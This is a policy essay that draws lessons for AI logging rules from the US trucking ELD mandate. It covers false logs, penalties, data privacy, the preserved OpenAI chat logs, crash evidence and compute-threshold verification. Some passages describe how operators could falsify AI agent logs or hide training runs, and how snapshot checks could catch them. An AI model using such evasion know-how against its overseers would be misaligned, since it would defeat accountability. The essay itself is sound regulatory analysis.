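Roadside inspections cannot come near a 36% chance of catching a given false day. During Roadcheck, the year's largest inspection campaign, inspectors examined about 17,800 drivers a day, including those inspected in Canada and Mexico. If the ELD rule covers 3 million drivers, as IIHS estimated, that is about 0.6% of them a day. An inspection can also expose false logs from earlier days, so the chance of catching any given false day may reach 1%. But a driver with three false days gets one 10-hour stop, not three, so earlier days add to the penalty only if the government fines him for them.

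These figures leave out some costs, such as losing a customer or being inspected more often. After its crash, Triton's score in the system that selects trucks for inspection rose from 61 to 97 out of 100. The figures also leave out the carrier's profit from the extra miles, which makes cheating more attractive to the company than the driver's pay suggests.

Drivers caught at the roadside also do not usually receive the maximum fine. Oregon's transport department confirmed to Overdrive that a driver caught with an entirely fabricated log must stop driving for 10 hours, the same penalty as for many other log violations. Triton paid $36,170 after a crash that killed three people, a sum that covered excess driving and a missed alcohol test as well as false records. At the assumed pay rate, 20 drivers hiding four hours a day would earn that much extra in 11 days. Triton received a conditional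 safety rating, which allowed it to keep operating.

### Outside records and penalties for AI logs

Question four is what outside record an inspector can compare with the log, and whether the penalty for getting caught exceeds the gain from cheating. The trucking cases suggest asking who can write to an AI log's stored records, since a company that runs its own logging system has the access that dishonest ELD vendors abused. An inspector would need to get a copy before the company had time to change it, and compare it with someone else's records, such as a cloud provider's bills or a bank's list of payments.

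Inspectors need to examine the account an entry is recorded under as carefully as the entry itself. A company could attribute an AI agent's decision to an employee who never saw it, much as Triton attributed driving to a man who was not in the truck. The log might describe the action accurately and still mislead anyone checking whether a person had approved it. Sign-in records or a conversation with the employee could expose this, as a telephone interview did in Triton's case.

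Penalties would have to reflect how rarely regulators are likely to catch a false log. If a developer saves $10 million by leaving a training run out of its compute log, and the regulator discovers one such omission in 20, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make honest logging cheaper. A fine on the scale of the trucking rule's $15,846 would not deter that developer even if inspectors caught every omission.

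## Who holds the logs and what else they are used for

In trucking, an inspector has to get a log from the driver or the carrier before comparing it with outside records. Leaving the data with the industry limits what the government sees, but it does much less to limit what employers, device makers and freight brokers can learn from the devices.

### Limits on officials

*Motor carrier responsibilities*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a carrier to keep ELD records for six months, with a back-up copy on a separate device, and to produce them in electronic form when an authorised official asks. It also requires carriers to protect drivers' privacy "in a manner consistent with sound business practices", which leaves each carrier to judge what that means.

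The 2012 statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 49*, is stricter with officials. It lets the Secretary of Transportation use ELD information only to enforce motor carrier safety rules and related regulations, and it lets officers use the information only to enforce the hours rules. An officer who infers from a log that a truck was speeding should therefore not use the log to write a ticket.

At the 2016 hearing, a Seventh Circuit judge asked whether officers would gradually start using the data for other purposes. The government's lawyer replied that the department's December 2015 policy also bound state officers. Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?* reported the exchange. The magazine had filed a freedom-of-information request for the policy, which suggests that drivers could not easily look up the limits on inspectors.

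### The agency's own copy

The 2016 ruling relied partly on the fact that the industry, rather than FMCSA, stored the data. The agency now stores some of it too. FMCSA's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024) describes a "central repository" for the files the agency receives during inspections, investigations and audits. Most logs never reach it, because officials collect a file only when they are checking a driver or carrier. Each file in the repository contains the driver's name and licence number, the truck's identification number and its recorded locations.

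The agency plans to use the files to check hours, test whether devices meet the technical standard, and research the enforcement of safety rules. The notice also allows the Department of Transportation to refer a file that indicates a violation of any civil or criminal law to the responsible federal, state, local or foreign agency. The department may share terrorism information from the files and give other agencies lists of names to match against their own.

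These are the department's general terms for its record systems, and they don't show that anyone has referred a driver's log to the immigration authorities, for example. They are still hard to reconcile with a statute that confines the data to trucking safety. The six-month period does not apply to FMCSA's copy. FMCSA deletes a file after copying its information into the agency's main database on carriers, so the information can remain there after the file is deleted.

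An AI regulator that collects logs during inspections would also build up its own collection, even if the law normally left the logs with companies. Congress would need to limit how long the regulator keeps its copies and which other agencies may see them.

### What employers do with the data

FMCSA's ban on harassment, like the 1988 statute, lets carriers monitor productivity, according to *Harassment of drivers prohibited* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The agency's guidance, *What are the differences between harassment and coercion?* (2017), narrows the ban further by counting a carrier's actions as harassment only if they led the driver to break an hours rule and the ELD played some part.

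A dispatcher who repeatedly presses a tired driver to drive therefore doesn't break the ban if the driver refuses. A driver who gives in may file a written complaint, but it has to describe the driver's own violation. If a carrier threatens to withhold work, the driver can turn to a separate ban on coercion, which also covers companies other than carriers.

Karen Levy's book *Data Driven* (2022) draws on years of fieldwork, including interviews with truckers and conversations with managers, regulators and labour organisers. Ari Waldman's review of the book in the online legal journal Jotwell retells one exchange. Starting at 12:57 p.m., a carrier's office sent a sleeping driver messages for 90 minutes, sometimes a minute apart. One read "Why aren't you rolling? You have hours". When the driver answered that a bad storm had stopped him, the office replied that the Weather Channel showed only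 a small rain shower in the area.

The office treated the driver's remaining legal hours as hours he ought to be driving. Under FMCSA's guidance, the messages would count as harassment only if he had then driven when the rules forbade it.

Levy's main argument in *Labor Under Many Eyes* concerns what carriers bought along with the logging device. Levy compares the mandate to a law requiring every worker to get a phone that makes calls. Hardly anyone sells a phone that only makes calls, so workers would end up carrying cameras and GPS receivers as well. Similarly, the ELD is often one module in a fleet management system that also tracks speed, fuel use and departures from the recommended route, and may include a camera that monitors the driver's eyelids for signs of tiredness. Insurers and companies that sell services to truckers want the data too. Regulators expected many carriers to buy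 these larger systems and based some of their cost estimates on them.

Levy's interviews are good evidence of how this monitoring works, but they can't show how common it is. The monitoring began before the mandate. Carriers had sought automatic records since the mid-1980s, and large fleets had widely adopted electronic logs by 2014. The mandate probably made the most difference at smaller companies, although owner-operators who work alone have no dispatcher to monitor them.

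### The harassment survey

After the 2011 ruling against it, FMCSA paid researchers to find out whether electronic logs led to harassment. The resulting report, *Attitudes of Truck Drivers and Carriers on the Use of Electronic Logging* (2014), draws on interviews with 628 drivers, who were paid $10 each, at 24 truck stops in April and May 2014. Of these drivers, 341 used electronic logs and 285 used paper. Interviewers asked them how often they experienced each of 14 kinds of contact with management, such as a request to drive while tired, and whether they considered it harassment. The report also includes an online survey of 865 carriers.

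Only 2% of drivers reported harassment that they attributed to the device's logging function. The researchers concluded that their evidence did not support blaming electronic logging for harassment. They compared the two groups 28 times, at two frequencies for each kind of contact, and found four statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce 1.4 on average (28 × 0.05).

Two of those differences favoured electronic logs. More drivers who used them received pay for customer delays, and their managers more often asked customers for realistic schedules. The other two pointed the opposite way:

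| Experience | Electronic logs | Paper logs |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption at an inappropriate time off duty, at least monthly | 37% | 23% |
| Unpaid wait of over two hours between loads, at least monthly | 41% | 30% |
| At least one of four events related to logging hours, at any time with the current company | 39% | 19% |

The last row comes from a separate set of questions. Most of that gap came from carriers contacting drivers to ask why a truck wasn't moving and changing the duty status in drivers' logs.

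The results depend on drivers' memories and honesty, and the researchers had no data from before the carriers adopted electronic logs. They also did not randomly assign drivers to electronic or paper logs. Of the drivers with electronic logs, 78% worked for companies with more than 100 trucks, compared with 31% of those with paper logs. The researchers adjusted for fleet size in part of their analysis but could not rule out other differences between the companies. The survey took place three years before the mandate, so it could not cover carriers that bought devices only to comply with it.

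The 2% figure is also compatible with Levy's argument, because the researchers separately counted harassment through a system's other features, which are her main concern.

The owner-operators' association disagreed that harassment was rare. The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of FMCSA's Attitude of Truck Drivers and Carriers* (2018) argued that the survey's own data showed it was far from rare. The disagreement is partly about whether to look at the percentage of drivers or the total number. Among drivers with electronic logs, 2% said that management asked them at least twice a month to drive while tired, and that they considered this harassment. If that share held for all 3 million drivers under the mandate, it would be 60,000 people.

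Levy suggests requiring companies to separate the mandatory recorder from their other monitoring tools, or to collect less data and delete it sooner. Regulators discussed requiring this kind of separation for trucks but did not adopt it. If an AI rule requires a company to log what its employees' AI agents do, the company could likewise use the log to rate the employees.

### Freight brokers and hackers

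By November 2026, freight brokers, who match shippers with carriers, had also begun using trucks' identification and location data from ELDs to verify carriers (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *ELD data takes on new role in fight against freight fraud*). A thief can copy a real carrier's name and paperwork, but would find it harder to copy its trucks' movements.

Honest carriers benefit from this, and the statute's limits on officials do not apply to private companies. But if brokers come to expect the data, a small carrier may have to share its drivers' locations to get work. Carriers would also have a new reason to falsify locations, and some vendors allegedly already edit logs.

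The devices can also give outsiders access to the data. Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily, researchers at Colorado State University, found three serious weaknesses in commonly used ELDs. An attacker could control a device wirelessly and send commands to the truck's network, or load malicious software onto the device. That software could potentially spread from truck to truck. CCJ's *Research highlights vulnerabilities in ELD cybersecurity* adds that hackers could steal a fleet's data. The Colorado State study does not report an attack on a working fleet.

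The mandate made such weaknesses more serious by putting connected devices in millions of trucks. Removing one device from the register may not help much because, as Wilkens pointed out, others may run on the same software. According to Land Line, OOIDA has since cited the security record of ELDs in opposing a separate FMCSA proposal for electronic truck identification.

An ELD needs to read data from the engine but does not need to send commands to the truck. Many AI activity recorders are similar, so a rule could require that they be able to read from the system they monitor but not control it.

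### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

A truck log shows where a truck was and when, while a chat log can show what somebody asked about an illness or a divorce. A court case has already shown how chat logs can be used for a purpose that users never expected.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained models on the newspaper's journalism without paying. The newspaper wanted to search ChatGPT's output for evidence, but OpenAI was deleting some of it. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). Days later she refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all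 of its ChatGPT data* reported that OpenAI appealed and called the order an "overreach" that put users' privacy at risk.

For about four and a half months, OpenAI kept chats it would normally have deleted because they were possible evidence in a lawsuit to which the users were not parties. The two sides then agreed to end this duty from 26 September 2025, and the judge approved the agreement on 9 October in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs already saved under the order, and Engadget noted exceptions for flagged accounts.

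In March 2026, Judge Wang told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The newspaper had a legitimate reason to want the logs, since they could show whether ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The case did not involve a logging law, and a law that made every AI company keep its users' conversations would give many more litigants records to request. A short retention period might not prevent this, because the 2025 order applied to data that was due for deletion. Congress could bar the use of mandatory logs in unrelated lawsuits, but some plaintiffs would then lose their best evidence.

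Logs can also expose companies' secrets. A competitor could learn from a compute log when a developer was training a large model and roughly how large it was. An agent log could reveal what a company pays its suppliers.

### Three places to keep an AI log

A rule can leave the log with the company that operates the AI system, send it to the regulator, or give it to a third party.

| Holder | Privacy | Tampering | Burden on small firms |
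|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | No new organisation sees the data, but the operator can reuse it | Operator can change entries before an inspector asks | Each firm pays for storage and security |
| Regulator | Government gains a large store that other agencies may want | Operator cannot change entries already delivered | No long-term storage, but constant reporting |
| Third party | One more company sees the data | Depends on who chooses and pays the holder | A fee, which is heaviest if it is the same for everyone |

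Trucking officially uses the first model but can work more like the third. Extra Mile, for example, told a court that only its vendor controlled its records. A vendor that the carrier chooses and pays is poorly suited to be an independent holder. An outside holder of AI logs would be more trustworthy if the regulator assigned it and the operator could not dismiss it.

The fee structure matters for small businesses. FMCSA estimated that the ELD system would cost $495 a year per truck, so an owner-operator with one truck would pay that amount once. If an AI log archive charged every customer a flat $5,000 a year, a one-person business would pay about ten times what an owner-operator was expected to pay for the whole ELD system. Charging by the number of entries would be fairer in most cases, but a small firm with a busy agent could still face a large bill.

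Giving everything to the regulator makes the most sense for compute logs, because few companies train the largest models and the records contain no customer conversations. A central store of system and agent logs would hold private material that thieves and other agencies would want. Central storage also would not expose entries that were false when the company sent them.

The operator could also keep the log and send an outside holder only a fingerprint of each day's entries, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector who later obtained the log could recalculate the code and compare the two. The outside holder would learn nothing about the contents, and storing the codes would cost very little. The fingerprint would not reveal events that the operator never recorded, and the operator would still have to keep the original safe.

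### Question five

The fifth of the six questions is who holds the log, who may read it and for what purpose. The trucking statute carefully sets out how officials may access and use the data, but the main limit on employers is a narrow ban on harassment, and brokers have found their own use for the data. An AI logging rule should also name the permitted uses for private readers, including the company that keeps the log. Its drafters could test the text by checking whether an employer could get the log to rank staff, an insurer to set a premium, or a lawyer to use in an unrelated lawsuit.

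## What the mandate did to compliance and crashes

For the mandate to make roads safer, carriers had to install the devices, drivers had to break the hours limits less often, and the shorter hours had to lead to fewer crashes. The evidence is good for the first two steps but much weaker for the third. The best-known study found no drop in crashes at the small carriers that the mandate affected most.

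### Devices and hours violations

Most carriers that needed a device soon had one. On 1 April 2018, inspectors began ordering drivers without a device off the road. Over roughly the next year, they cited 30,082 drivers in 3,647,994 driver inspections (0.8%) for having neither an ELD nor a permitted older recorder, according to Business Fleet. Some of the inspected drivers were exempt, so the share among drivers who needed a device was somewhat higher.

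Hours violations also fell quickly. The share of driver inspections in which inspectors found at least one fell 56%, from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. The full effect may have been larger, because the mandate took effect on December 18, 2017, and many trucks already had devices. ATA has told the Department of Transportation that violations such as driving too long have dropped "by more than 50 percent" since the mandate began, but the claim, quoted in FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, has no denominator or end date.

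The academics Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller found a similar fall. In the 2019 version of their research, inspectors found an hours violation in 6% of inspections before the mandate, 3.8% during the 15 weeks of light enforcement, and 2.5% after that, according to Supply Chain Dive. Their starting figure is about five times FMCSA's, probably because they counted different violations at a different set of carriers.

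Independent owner-operators improved the most. The share of their inspections that found an intentional violation, such as a false log, fell from 10.6% to 8.0% and then to 6.0%, according to *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in MH&L News. The rate then levelled off at 5% to 6%. The article suggests that some drivers still find it worthwhile to cheat because inspections are so rare.

The true fall could be larger or smaller than the recorded one, because inspectors miss some altered electronic logs but also missed some false paper ones. Inspectors also do not pick trucks at random. According to *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023), they favour trucks that look suspect, carriers with poor records and trucks that nobody has inspected for a long time. The percentages therefore describe only inspected drivers.

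Freight prices give a check on compliance that does not depend on logs. Many loads move at spot prices, negotiated trip by trip. Before the mandate, carriers drove more when spot prices were high and less when they were low. Walton College's *Has the ELD Mandate Affected Trucking Prices* reports a later study by Miller, Scott and Brent Williams, which found that the mandate limited carriers' ability to do this. If drivers had only learned to produce better-looking logs, they could have kept driving extra hours whenever prices rose, so the study is good evidence that at least some of them really drove less.

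### FMCSA's forecast

In 2015 FMCSA estimated that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas's Walton College. It first estimated how far the devices would reduce hours violations, using the five-carrier study of 8,545 inspections of 5,792 vehicles that the Seventh Circuit later found adequate. It then estimated how many crashes that reduction would prevent, using a model based on 9.7 million roadside inspections and traffic stops. The model estimates how many crashes officials prevent when they find violations and make drivers correct them.

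Each step involved a questionable assumption. The five carriers had chosen to monitor their drivers, so they may have been more willing than most to obey the rules. The model also relied on the assumption that drivers who stop breaking the hours limits don't change their driving in other ways, such as speeding to make up for lost time.

Liang's research raises a further doubt about using roadside inspections to predict safety. Liang matched the inspection records of more than 23 million trucks, from 1996 to 2018, with police crash reports. A truck's accident rate rose by 44.6% immediately after an inspection, from 6.37 to about 9.2 accidents per 100,000 trucks, and the increase lasted at least 14 days. Liang attributes this to drivers taking less care because they know inspectors rarely recheck a truck that was just inspected. The extra accidents come to 1,803 a year, almost as many as FMCSA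 expected the logging mandate to prevent. Because Liang compares each truck with itself a few days earlier, the results don't include accidents that drivers avoid because they might be inspected at any time. Still, they suggest that finding a violation does not reliably make a truck safer in the following weeks.

Even an accurate forecast would be hard to confirm from national totals. Combination trucks, which pull trailers, were in roughly 3,000 fatal crashes a year from 2016 to 2021, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). These crashes killed about 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles each year. Saving 26 lives would reduce those deaths by 0.8%, far less than they could change for unrelated reasons.

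The possible gain may also be limited. A federal study cited in the 2015 rulemaking found that driver fatigue was a factor in truck crashes that killed an average of 85 people a year from 2005 to 2009, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Investigators probably miss some cases, but if the figure is roughly right, FMCSA expected its recorder to prevent nearly a third of these deaths.

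### Fewer hours violations, more speeding

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, compared the forecast with actual crashes, using about four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from 1 January 2017 to 1 September 2018. Broadly, a crash is recordable if someone dies, someone needs medical treatment away from the scene, or a vehicle has to be towed.

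Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years before the mandate, so it changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these carriers as a comparison group. Their method, differences-in-differences, subtracts the change at the comparison carriers from the change at small carriers after the mandate, to account for everything else that happened that year.

The raw figures for unsafe driving, from the researchers' 2019 article in MH&L News, show how this works. Officers recorded an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week by independent owner-operators in the first eight months of 2017, and 356 a week in the same months of 2018. That is a rise of 43.4%. Violations by large carriers that own their trucks rose by 6.5%, which suggests that most of the increase at the owner-operators had some cause specific to small carriers. The published 2021 estimate, after further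 adjustment, is smaller. Single-truck carriers had 26% more unsafe-driving violations because of the mandate and 43% fewer hours violations, according to Walton College. (The 43% fall in hours violations and the 43.4% raw rise in unsafe driving are similar by coincidence.)

Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers, and may have risen. Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, reports a 9% increase at carriers with 2 to 20 trucks.

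The researchers call this pattern offense displacement, a criminology term for closer policing of one offense leading people to commit another. In trucking, the likely cause is pay by the mile, because drivers who can no longer hide extra hours can protect their income by covering more miles within the legal limit.

FreightWaves describes a trip that shows the time pressure on drivers. Lisa and Lee Schmitt, who drive together, came on duty at 9 a.m. in Minnesota to collect 42,000 pounds of eggs. A trailer repair and slow loading kept them there until 2 p.m., and they had to stop driving by 11 p.m. The drive to Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should have taken six hours, so they arrived in time. Had it been 510 miles, averaging 60 mph would have left only half an hour for traffic and parking. Averaging 65 mph would have added 39 minutes to that margin. Scott told FreightWaves that some drivers had said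 they would be "racing against the clock".

Walton College notes that researchers have found only a fairly limited link between fatigue and fatal truck crashes, and a much stronger one between unsafe driving and fatal crashes. A modest increase in speeding could therefore cancel the safety benefit of a large improvement in compliance with hours limits.

### Weak points in the design

The method works only if small and very large carriers would have changed in the same way without the mandate, and they may not have. Independent owner-operators can quickly take extra loads when prices rise, whereas large carriers do more of their work under contract. If small carriers drove more miles in 2018 for that reason, they would have had more crashes and speeding violations even without the devices. The researchers adjusted for total freight shipments and the number of registered carriers, but neither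 figure measures how many miles carriers of each size drove.

The comparison group is also very small, so one company's new safety programme or one bad year could noticeably move the average of its eight carriers. The number of carriers is also uncertain, since Lockridge gives seven.

The choice of months also affects the crash figures. Overdrive found that independent owner-operators averaged 154 crashes a week before the mandate and 160 after strict enforcement began, a rise of 4%. When the researchers compared the same months of 2017 and 2018, the rise was 11.6%, a fairer comparison because it does not mix winter with summer. For all carriers, weekly crashes went from 1,717 before the mandate to 1,912 during light enforcement, then to 1,703 after strict enforcement began, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*. Light enforcement ran from mid-December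 to the end of March, so winter weather may explain much of the temporary rise.

Land Line, which OOIDA publishes, also gives an estimate of 2,290 to 3,266 additional crashes a year. That would be 44 to 63 more a week, but the recorded total fell by 14 a week. The estimate can be right only if crashes would otherwise have fallen much further.

FMCSA's forecast works out to about 35 fewer crashes a week, or 2% of the total, and the study could easily have missed a change that small. Among one-truck carriers, a 2% fall would be about 3 crashes a week. A weekly count of 154 varies by about 12 through chance alone (√154), and the average over the 22 weeks of strict enforcement is still uncertain by about 2.6 (12 ÷ √22). But large carriers already had the devices, so the benefit should have been concentrated at small ones, where a larger effect would have been easier to detect. The study is therefore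 fairly good evidence against a large improvement at small carriers and weak evidence against a small one.

During those 22 weeks, drivers were also learning to use the devices, and customers had had little time to speed up their loading docks. Some of the displacement might have faded as schedules adapted.

Enforcement also changed during the study. An officer has to stop a truck to record a speeding violation, so the count depends partly on how many trucks officers stop. If they stopped more small carriers' trucks in 2018 to check for devices, they would have found more speeding too. The researchers adjusted for the number of inspections by carrier size, which solves part of the problem. Crash counts do not depend on how many trucks officers stop, so the finding that crashes did not fall is more reliable than the finding that drivers sped more.

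CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes a critic of the speeding result, who found that speeding violations fell across the industry in the eight months after April 2018. He credited telematics, the fleet-tracking systems that report a truck's speed to the office, because drivers tend to slow down when the office can see their speed. He did not dispute the crash finding.

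Both results could be true. Drivers whose employers monitor speed may slow down, while owner-operators, who have no office to report to, may speed up. Displacement would then depend on what else is monitored. That would be an argument for wider monitoring, which would intrude further on drivers.

### Other evidence on crashes

By contrast, a study from before the mandate found that trucks with the devices had a total crash rate 11.7% lower than trucks without them, after adjustment for the year, the carrier and other safety equipment. The data covered 82,943 crashes and 15.6 billion miles at 11 medium and large carriers. Most were big for-hire fleets that had chosen to install the devices and had managers who could act on the data, so the result is weak evidence about a one-truck business that bought a device because the law required it.

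The OOIDA Foundation (2018) questioned whether obeying the hours rules is linked to safer driving. It found that carriers that own their trucks complied better than carriers that do not, yet had 5.2 crashes per 100 trucks in 2015, against 3.5 for the others. Overdrive found a similar pattern in the academics' 2019 figures, where larger carriers generally had fewer hours violations and higher crash rates. Neither comparison shows that compliance causes crashes. Trucks in large fleets may cover more miles in a year or drive more of them in heavy traffic, and crash counts per truck don't account for either.

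National crash figures have worsened since the mandate, but they are hard to interpret. In *ELDs and highway safety*, Overdrive and its sister business RigDig found that crashes were roughly flat from 2014 to 2017, then rose every year through 2021 except 2020, the first year of the pandemic. FreightWaves reported that fatal truck crashes per 100 million truck miles rose 5.4% from 2016 to 2020. It also reported that the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in the data through 2023, so any early fall in speeding did not last.

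These comparisons have no control group, and the pandemic changed traffic. FMCSA also loosened the hours rules on 29 September 2020, so later logs show compliance with different limits. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the agency's comparison of the 33 months before that change with the 12 months after it was inconclusive. When FreightWaves asked about the mandate's effect five years after it began, FMCSA declined to comment on the record.

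### Tampering and crash rates

The crash figure that ATA cited in November 2026 came from a CVSA study, which combined US inspections from the May Roadcheck campaign with two years of carriers' crash and inspection records. Carriers cited for tampering with electronic logging devices had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers' (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). Inspectors put 7.31% of those carriers' drivers out of service, compared with 3.42% at other carriers (FleetOwner, 2026, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations*).

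CVSA warned that these are associations. Inspectors pay more attention to carriers with bad safety records, so a carrier that has had several crashes is more likely to be inspected and caught tampering, even if its rivals tamper just as often. The group of cited carriers is also probably small, since Roadcheck produced only 146 tampering orders across North America.

The true gap between carriers that tampered and honest carriers could also be wider than 55.7%. The comparison group includes carriers that tampered without getting caught, which makes it look more dangerous than a group of only honest carriers would.

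The study is most useful for deciding which carriers to inspect. A tampering citation appears to identify a carrier that deserves scrutiny, whatever the reason for its crashes. The study cannot show how many crashes the mandate prevented, because it compares carriers with each other rather than trucking with and without the rule.

### The argument over repeal

The Trump administration asked the public how it could deregulate freight transport, and ATA and OOIDA used the request to argue over the mandate. FreightWaves reported their comments to the Department of Transportation:

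| | ATA | OOIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Hours violations have fallen by more than 50% | No data since December 2017 suggest that the devices reduce crashes |
| Main complaint | Opponents blame the devices for problems caused by the hours rules | Small businesses have borne most of a $1.8 billion cost |
| What it wants | Keep the mandate and consider more flexible hours rules | Repeal it, or exempt small carriers with a proven safety record and certify the devices |

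The two associations largely agree on the facts. OOIDA did not dispute that compliance had improved, and ATA's main figure concerns compliance rather than crashes. ATA values an accurate record of hours in itself, because the limits mean little if nobody can check them, while OOIDA judges the mandate by the crashes it was supposed to prevent.

OOIDA is right that there is no good evidence of fewer crashes since the mandate began, but the evidence that the mandate made roads more dangerous is too weak to justify repeal on its own. The association's cost figure leaves out the paperwork savings, which FMCSA expected to exceed the cost. Owner-operators may doubt that the time saved is worth that much to them, but the calculation should include it.

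A practical problem with OOIDA's fallback proposal is that inspectors rarely see any one truck, so a one-truck carrier may have a clean record simply because nobody has checked it. Exempting such carriers would also remove the devices from the group whose hours violations fell the most.

Changing the hours rules addresses the cause of displacement more directly. Scott, Balthrop and Miller suggested more flexible limits because delays at loading docks hurt small carriers most. Large carriers can often leave a trailer and pick up another that is ready, while a small carrier's driver has to wait. A 2018 federal study found that 15 extra minutes of waiting raised the expected crash rate by 6.2%, according to FreightWaves. The mandate remains in force, but FMCSA plans pilot programs on flexible hours for 2027, which could test this idea if the agency records participants' crashes as well as their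 hours.

### Question six

The sixth question is whether anybody measures the harm itself or only the logged behaviour. In trucking, police were already reporting crashes for carriers with and without the devices. Without those reports, the mandate would look like a complete success, because hours violations fell by 43%.

An AI logging rule may have no such record. If a law requires logs from hiring tools to prevent discrimination, regulators would need to know how often the tools discriminated before the law began, from a source other than the companies that keep the logs. They could, for example, send matched test applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, and repeat the test every year.

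FMCSA also made the effect harder to measure by giving nearly every carrier the same deadline, which left researchers with eight very large companies as a comparison group. An AI regulator could assign similar companies different start dates by lottery, then compare those already logging with those still waiting. This would not work for compute logs, because only a few developers train the largest models and the worst harms the logs are meant to prevent may never have happened. Regulators would have to settle for an intermediate test there, such as whether the logs led them to examine a model they would otherwise have missed.

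Drafters should also decide in advance which unlogged behaviour to watch. Suppose a rule requires a log entry each time an employee approves an AI agent's payment. Staff under pressure to work quickly could approve every payment without reading it, and the log would still show perfect compliance. A regulator could test for this by inserting a few obviously wrong payments and counting how many the staff approve.

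## Logging the computing power used to train AI models

Laws in the European Union, California and New York use computing power to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. All three rely on the developer's own count, much as inspectors once relied on what truckers wrote in their logbooks. Researchers have proposed several ways for others to check that count, and some have tested whether power-meter readings can reveal a training run as reliably as engine data shows that a truck is being driven.

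### Thresholds in law

The laws' thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications that a chip performs.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 operations | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
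| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Similar duties for developers above the same revenue | 1 January 2027 |

California's total for computing power includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The EU also requires developers to document the number of operations and the training time. None of the three laws requires a cloud company to keep a second record.

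Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, temporarily required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained a large model useful for cyberattacks. In September it proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers on their large training runs and from owners of large computing clusters on their hardware. Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and neither appears to have become law since.

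Even together, the two proposals would have left most American training runs with only one record, the developer's own report. A US cloud company renting to a US developer would have reported only its hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud*, the 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues, would fill this gap by having cloud companies verify what their largest customers report.

### The size of a large training run

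Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, the run uses 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs about $174 million. A project of this size is hard to hide from the electricity company, the landlord and the staff.

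But chip-hours alone don't measure the size of a run. The same run would need only about 13,000 newer chips that each achieve 10^15 useful operations a second. A compute log therefore has to record the type of chip, and the regulator has to publish a rate for converting chip-hours into operations.

### Shavit's snapshots

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed the most detailed early scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit assumed that a developer would cheat only if it could still appear to comply, an assumption that also fits the carriers that paid vendors for logs that looked compliant.

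Shavit's scheme relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A chip holds part of the weights in memory while training a model, and its firmware (built-in control software) would occasionally save a copy as a fingerprint of the run. The developer would separately keep a transcript of each run, containing the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

An inspector would then pick chips at random and ask the developer for the transcript that matches each snapshot. Together they would check that the training described in the transcript would very probably have produced those weights. A snapshot with no matching transcript would expose an undeclared run. The transcript would also show how many operations the run used, so the inspector could compare that number with a legal threshold.

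Random checks work unusually well for AI training because one chip can expose the whole run, whereas a roadside inspector who stops one truck learns about only one driver. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a run. If every chip keeps its snapshots, an inspector who examines 12 chips chosen at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one from the secret run (1 − 0.68^12). If the secret run used only 1,000 chips, the inspector would have to examine about 460 for the same chance, but a run of 10^26 operations would take nearly eight years on that many chips.

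These odds depend on the inspector having a complete list of the developer's chips. Shavit therefore proposed that the countries that make chips track where each one goes. By 2023 companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find or upgrade them. He also acknowledged that the scheme would miss small training runs and could not stop anyone from copying a finished model. He presented it as a design with unsolved technical problems, and nobody appears to have used the whole system.

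### One run at five providers

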